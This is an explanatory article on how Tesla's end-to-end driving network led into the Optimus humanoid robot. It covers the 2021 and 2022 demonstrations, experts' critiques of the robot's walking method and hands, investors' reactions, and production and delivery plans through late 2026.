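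Tesla has since replaced the separate stages of its driving software with one network that turns camera video and a few other inputs directly into steering and acceleration. Elluswamy (2026), in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, justified this with the example of a puddle. The rules to avoid puddles and to stay out of the oncoming lane can conflict, and the right choice depends on the whole scene, including whether the driver's view is blocked. The network can still output a three-dimensional reconstruction, but Tesla no longer passes a grid of voxels to a separate planner. The reconstruction is now made with Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many soft-edged blobs. Engineers use such outputs in training and to check what the network has detected.

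### A robot on wheels and a robot on legs

In 2021 Musk called Tesla's cars "semi-sentient robots on wheels" and said it made sense to put the same technology into a humanoid. Lex Fridman, an AI researcher and podcaster, agreed. In his video *Tesla AI Day Highlights*, he argued that the networks and the labelling system could be used for almost any robot with cameras and motors, at home or in a factory.

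A year later, Milan Kovac, Autopilot's director of engineering, had a working example. He said most of the components had moved over quite easily because "we're just moving from a robot on wheels to a robot on legs". According to Robotics 24/7's *Tesla Shares More Details About Optimus Humanoid Robot* (2022), he added that the robot used the same occupancy network, but that Tesla had to train it on different data and that walking was "very different from cars". The robot also had to find its way indoors without GPS, so Tesla trained networks to track visual features from one frame to the next and estimate the robot's position from them.

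The computer scientist Dave Touretzky was very impressed. He noted in *notes from Tesla's AI Day* (2022), an email to a teachers' list, that Optimus ran the car's software for detecting obstacles and planning a path. Both tasks involve moving through a space without hitting anything, which is where a car and a walking robot have the most in common.

In IEEE Spectrum's *For Better or Worse, Tesla Bot Is Exactly What We Expected* (2022), Ackerman called the robot's occupancy grid "very car-ish" because it prioritized keeping the robot far away from anything it might run into. He objected that a useful robot has to touch the objects it works with. He accepted that Tesla could adapt the system, but asked how hard this would be and whether it would work better than software designed for robots with arms.

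In 2021 he had been highly sceptical that Tesla could transfer much from the car, but he now found it impressive "that they were able to port much at all". He said he was more optimistic, and that software able to work across different machines could be huge for the field.

The occupancy network can help a robot reach for something, since the robot has to locate an object before picking it up. But the robot needs much finer detail than the car. In the made-up grid above, a single voxel could hold more than a hundred coffee cups. When asked about this in 2023, Elluswamy said the car and the robot could use different voxel sizes, depending on how much memory and computing Tesla was willing to use. A two-metre cube would contain 8 million one-centimetre voxels, which is a lot but not unreasonable.

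Smaller voxels would still not show how heavy or slippery a cup is, or how firmly to grip it. Elluswamy had raised this problem about flying paper, and it matters much more for a robot, because a car can usually avoid the object.

Elluswamy expected world models to help here too, saying in 2023 that a model should be able to generate video of a hand reaching for a cup just as it generates video of a lane change. By February 2026, Tesla's model could produce footage of a robot opening a drawer, and Elluswamy called the driving network a foundation for robotics in general. The footage is evidence that the car and the robot can share a video model. It is weaker evidence that the model can help a robot handle objects, because a video of a drawer opening can look convincing even if the model is wrong about the force needed on the handle.

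### The evidence from 2026

So far, the robots' work in factories supports Ackerman. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*, summarised a September report by the technology publication The Information that Optimus robots still could not handle generalised tasks. According to the report, those working in Tesla's factories stayed in tightly controlled, supervised areas and were programmed by Tesla for specific jobs. This account is second-hand, but Tesla's own statements a month later were broadly consistent with it.

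On an earnings call in October, Musk said Tesla was still working through problems with the architecture of the robot's AI (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). Tesla also lacks a fleet of robots to collect data as its cars do. It plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots and have them practise tasks in what it calls an Optimus Academy. Musk promised a video, within a month or two, of Optimus doing tasks nobody had programmed in advance. The car's software and data were not enough, but Lambert noted that every company making humanoids was struggling with the same problems, so Tesla's difficulties don't show that starting from a car was a mistake.

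The academy could produce a lot of data, with 20,000 robots practising around the clock recording about 55 years of it a day, though Elluswamy put the fleet's potential at roughly 500 years of driving a day. Tesla may find the drivers harder to replace, because they pay for the cars and, most of the time, demonstrate the right way to drive them. Tesla has to pay for the robots itself, and much of what they record at first will be failed attempts.

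## What did Tesla show of Optimus, and how did experts and investors judge it?

Tesla had no robot to show when it announced Optimus in 2021. A year later it brought out two, only one of which could walk. Most roboticists thought the team had worked remarkably fast but built a fairly ordinary humanoid. Tesla started making Optimus on a high-volume factory line in 2026, but doesn't expect to deliver any to other companies until around the end of 2027. The hand, which several experts questioned in 2022, is still one of the hardest parts.

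### A dancer in a bodysuit

Near the end of the first AI Day, a performer in a robot costume made stiff, mechanical movements and then danced. Morris (2021), in *Elon Musk unveils Tesla robot, baffling analysts and thrilling the Internet*, expected months of memes.

The planned robot was 5 feet 8 inches tall and weighed 125 pounds (57 kilograms). It would carry 45 pounds, lift 150 and have a screen for a face. Musk half-jokingly assured people that they could outrun it, at its top speed of about five miles an hour, or overpower it. According to The Drive's *Person in Robot Costume Actually Good Metaphor*, the design had 40 actuators, the motor units that move its joints. That was 12 more than Boston Dynamics' humanoid robot Atlas. Musk thought Tesla would have a prototype within the next year, but warned that it "probably won't work" at first.

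Ackerman, the IEEE Spectrum editor, predicted at the time that Tesla would probably build some sort of robot by Musk's date. It wouldn't look much like the pictures, but it would stand, perhaps walk, and maybe survive a shove and pick things up. He expected slow progress after that, because the hard part was "getting that robot to do useful stuff". He quoted this forecast in the magazine a year later.

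### Two robots in 2022

The first robot on stage at the second AI Day was a rough development model nicknamed Bumble C, with exposed wires and actuators that Musk called "semi-off-the-shelf". It walked out slowly, turned, waved and made a few dance moves. Tesla said it had never walked without a tether before, which Ackerman found baffling, since the team could have tried this beforehand. He also pointed out that Tesla might have scripted every movement, so the walk didn't show how well the robot could keep its balance if something went wrong.

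The second robot was sleeker and closer to the 2021 pictures. Tesla had designed its actuators, battery and control system, and Musk said it was fairly close to what the company would put into production. It wasn't ready to walk. Staff wheeled it out and carried it to a small podium, where it waved and raised a knee, according to DW's *Musk's new humanoid disappoints robot experts* (2022). Krisher and O'Brien counted three men carrying it. Ackerman warned readers not to assume that the second robot could do what the first had done.

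Tesla's engineers then described the newer design. Its body had 28 degrees of freedom, or independent ways to move, and each hand had another 11. Each hand had six actuators, so if the body had one for each of its movements, the total was still the 40 actuators announced in 2021. The robot weighed 73 kilograms, 16 more than planned. Tesla said the 2.3-kilowatt-hour battery would last about a full day of work. Over an eight-hour shift, that leaves an average of just under 290 watts for all the motors and the computer. Ackerman expected Tesla to manage this because it knows a lot about batteries, though it hadn't yet demonstrated it.

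The extra weight matters for safety. Tesla explained how it was designing the robot to fall without serious damage to itself and get up again, but Ackerman asked what would happen to a person standing next to it when it fell.

Tesla showed Optimus doing useful work only on video. The development robot carried a box to a table, lifted a watering can and placed a metal bar in what looked like a factory machine. Ackerman found the watering can lift somewhat impressive because the can's narrow handle is tricky to grip. In another clip, the robot picked up an object and moved it towards a bin, but the video cut away just before it let go. The Decoder's *Tesla's Optimus robot* reports that Jonathan Aitken of the University of Sheffield noticed a cable attached to the robot in the videos and asked whether it was for safety or supplied power and instructions. The roboticist Ken Goldberg wondered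 how much of what Tesla showed was autonomous and how much a person was controlling remotely. Tesla could have answered many of these questions by publishing unedited footage with the number of failed attempts.

### An old way to walk

Christian Hubicki, a robotics professor at Florida State University, thought he recognised Optimus's walking method as the zero-moment point, which roboticists had relied on for decades and Honda used in its humanoid Asimo.

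The zero-moment point is the spot on the floor where a robot's weight and the inertia of its moving body, taken together, have no tendency to tip it over. If the spot is inside the area covered by the feet on the ground, the robot stays upright. If it reaches the edge of a foot, the robot starts to rotate over that edge. For a robot that keeps its body at a constant height, the position of this point is roughly

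p = x − (h ÷ g) × a

where x is the horizontal position of the robot's centre of mass, h is the height of that centre, a is its forward acceleration and g is gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a robot is standing on one foot 24 centimetres long, with its centre of mass 90 centimetres above the middle of the foot. That leaves 12 centimetres of foot behind the middle. If the robot accelerates forward at 1 metre per second squared, the zero-moment point moves back by about 9 centimetres, and the robot stays balanced. At 1.5 metres per second squared, the point would have to move back by almost 14 centimetres, past the heel, so the robot tips backwards.

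The walking software therefore plans the footsteps first and then finds a body movement that keeps the point under the feet. This works well on a flat floor but produces a cautious, flat-footed walk, whereas people let themselves fall forward a little and catch themselves with the next step. A bump or an uneven floor can also invalidate the robot's plan, and Ackerman thought Optimus would have trouble with either. He also thought its movement was not quite up to the standard of the 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge, a competition for rescue robots.

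Hubicki called the method "pretty safe, but not mind-blowing in 2022". His overall reaction, as quoted by The Verge, was "Am I blown away? No. Am I laughing? No." Georgia Chalvatzaki of the Technical University of Darmstadt found the demonstration less impressive than what Asimo could do 20 years earlier, but she was excited by the prospect of cheap hardware that university laboratories could use.

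A conservative walk was a sensible choice for a team in a hurry. Tesla's employees said they had been working on Optimus for six to eight months, which puts the start in early 2022, several months after the dancer. Ackerman called the pace "nuts", and Hubicki, Aitken, Chalvatzaki and Dennis Hong, the roboticist who considered the event a recruiting success, also praised it. The speed was good evidence about the team but weaker evidence about the robot's future, because the team could draw on decades of published work to make it walk and much less to make it useful.

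### The five-fingered hand

Tesla gave the robot four fingers and a thumb because it would have to use tools made for people. Motors pulled cables to close the fingers, and springs opened them again. The hand had six actuators for 11 degrees of freedom, so some joints had to move together, which kept down the number of parts. Tesla designed the hand to carry a nine-kilogram bag.

Ackerman was a little surprised by the cables, which tend to wear out sooner than other drives and are harder to keep calibrated. Henrik Christensen, a robotics professor in San Diego, wasn't sure that a robot needs five fingers and said he had seen no solid argument for them "beyond hand waving". Cynthia Yeung, head of product at the warehouse-robot start-up Plus One Robotics, pointed out that such companies use simpler grippers. She had a commercial interest, but her point was easy to check and Christensen largely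 agreed.

The harshest review of the hardware came from Will Jackson, who runs Engineered Arts, a British maker of humanoid robots for entertainment. He called the design heavy, clumsy and inefficient and the hands "very basic", and liked only a clutch in the finger mechanism. He also thought the crowd was cheering because it wanted to interact with a humanoid, and that Musk had misread it by offering one that could lift a pipe in a car factory. Jackson sells robots for people to interact with, so one would expect him to say this, though he may still have been right about the crowd.

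Animesh Garg, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who also worked for Nvidia, defended the human shape by comparing the robot to a self-driving car. Both are expensive to develop and earn nothing until they work, but a self-driving car can use existing roads, and a robot shaped like a person can work in existing buildings. Garg thought the hands could carry a decent load but seemed slow to respond. Overall, he called the design "a very good first step", as quoted in Nautilus' *Is Tesla’s New Humanoid Robot “Optimus” an AI Gamechanger?* (2022).

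Garg's argument works best for a robot that does many different jobs in one place. If a factory needs only one of those jobs, a fixed arm with a two-fingered gripper will usually be cheaper and more reliable, and the factory can arrange the workplace around it.

### What was it for?

In *Sub-Optimal*, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus mainly complained that Tesla had not named a first big application or explained why it needed a humanoid "rather than e.g. just an arm". He also saw almost no plan for the robot's intelligence beyond motor control. A robot in a home has to deal with unfamiliar objects, and with people and pets who come and go. It also has to decide what is safe to do and work out what people mean when that differs from what they say.

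The first complaint was slightly unfair, because Musk said during the audience questions that Optimus would begin by carrying parts around a Tesla factory or loading them into conventional robots. Milan Kovac, the Autopilot engineer, said the team would start on a real factory task within weeks. Ackerman thought Tesla had a substantial advantage because it could be its own first customer. But he had trouble imagining a factory job that a humanoid would do better than another kind of robot, and neither Musk nor Kovac described one.

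On intelligence, Marcus disputed Musk's suggestion that Tesla would succeed because it would have the most data and computing power. He doubted that Tesla had more data from humanoids than Google or Boston Dynamics did, and thought it would need to sell a lot of robots to collect that data. Tesla's plan for an Optimus Academy suggests that he was right about the shortage. He also argued that bigger neural networks and more data would not be enough without a fundamentally new idea. Tesla's slow progress doesn't show whether he was right about that, because its robots also have mechanical problems and have so far had little data to learn from.

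Musk guessed that Optimus would cost "much less than $20,000" once Tesla was making millions of them. He said people would be able to order one within three years, or probably five at most, but didn't make clear whether he meant companies or households. Ackerman agreed that designing a robot for mass production from the start was a good idea, but called the figures "basically meaningless at the moment". Tesla didn't yet have a finished design, so it couldn't reliably estimate what one would cost to make.

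### What investors thought

Daniel Ives, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, called the robot announced in 2021 "an absolute head-scratcher" that would irritate investors, who were already worried about safety and about competition from other electric carmakers. He wanted Musk to concentrate on better batteries and more factory capacity, and he put the robot in the same category as Tesla's robotaxis.

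Investors hardly reacted. Tesla held the event on a Thursday evening, after trading had closed, and its shares rose about 1% the next day. They may have agreed with Ives that the robot was a distraction but not expected Tesla to spend enough on it to matter.

The shares did much worse after the second event, falling by almost 9% on Monday, 3 October 2022. The day before, Tesla had reported that it delivered 343,830 cars in the third quarter, a record for the company but fewer than analysts expected. Tesla showed Optimus and reported the deliveries while the market was closed, so their effects on the share price can't be separated. The delivery figures are the more likely cause of the fall because they affected that year's revenue, while Optimus was years away from producing any.

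Tesla has since gone much further in the direction Ives disliked. In 2026 it stopped making the Model S and Model X cars and used their space at its factory in Fremont, California, for Optimus. In the third quarter its net profit fell by 43% from a year earlier, while research spending rose by 69%, according to *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026), a report on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Optimus is only one reason for the higher spending, but investors are now funding it before Tesla has reported any separate revenue from it.

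### Production and delivery by late 2026

Musk kept his first promise to within about a month, as Tesla showed a working prototype 13 months after announcing the robot. His production forecasts have been less reliable. He predicted 5,000 robots for 2025, but Tesla probably missed that target, according to TechYes.

In its second-quarter 2026 report, Tesla said it had begun construction for Optimus at Fremont and expected to start production later in the year. Production had started by October. In the third-quarter report, quoted in Chinese by 胡 (2026) in *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表*, Tesla described the robots from the Fremont line as its first of production quality and said it had shown that its manufacturing process was suitable for a commercial product. But it gave no figures for output, orders or sales, and left the entry for Optimus capacity blank.

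Tesla designed the line to build a million robots a year, or about 20,000 a week. On the October earnings call, Musk said reaching that rate would take at least a year, Lambert reported. A month earlier, Lambert had put production at hundreds a week, less than 5% of the target. On the second-quarter call, Musk had prepared investors for a slow start, saying that Tesla had to create a supply chain from nothing or make the parts itself, according to a transcript on AllMind. The robot has about 10,000 parts, and a shortage of any one of them can hold up the line.

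Musk now expects the first deliveries of Optimus to other companies around the end of 2027, for industrial jobs that are dangerous, repetitive or run around the clock. The longer of his two estimates from 2022 was five years, which ends in September 2027. That estimate was for orders, so Tesla could still meet it by taking some before deliveries begin. It looks much too optimistic for anyone who pictured a robot at home.

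Before those deliveries, Tesla has to make the robot durable. Musk said on the October call that it mustn't wear out after a month of use. An Optimus engineer called the hand one of the most difficult pieces of hardware and said custom gears were still a reliability concern. Musk explained that fingers have to be soft enough to handle delicate objects and tough enough for constant use, and that a robot's skin doesn't heal. In 2022, Ackerman had worried about the durability of the hand's cables. Tesla's current difficulties come from the same decision to build a complicated hand, though they aren't exactly the ones he described.

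Besides better materials, the robot needs to control how hard it presses. Suppose an arm is moving a pen to a whiteboard that is a few millimetres closer than expected. If the arm keeps moving toward its target position, it will push harder and harder, so it needs to sense the resistance and limit its force. Engineers have long known how to do this in conventional robots, but the roboticist Pulkit Agrawal said it was not yet widespread in modern machine learning, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026).

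Fortune's *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough* (2025) reported that a robot's collapse at an event had led people to question how autonomous it was, much as Goldberg had in 2022. On the October call, Musk complained that many humanoid demonstrations only run scripted routines. He also claimed that no competitor was close to Tesla, but Lambert thought the Chinese company XPeng and Boston Dynamics were at least as far along.

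At the shareholder meeting on 3 December 2026, Musk said he expected Tesla to be making a useful Optimus at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). That leaves Tesla about a year to finish the hand and increase production at least twentyfold.
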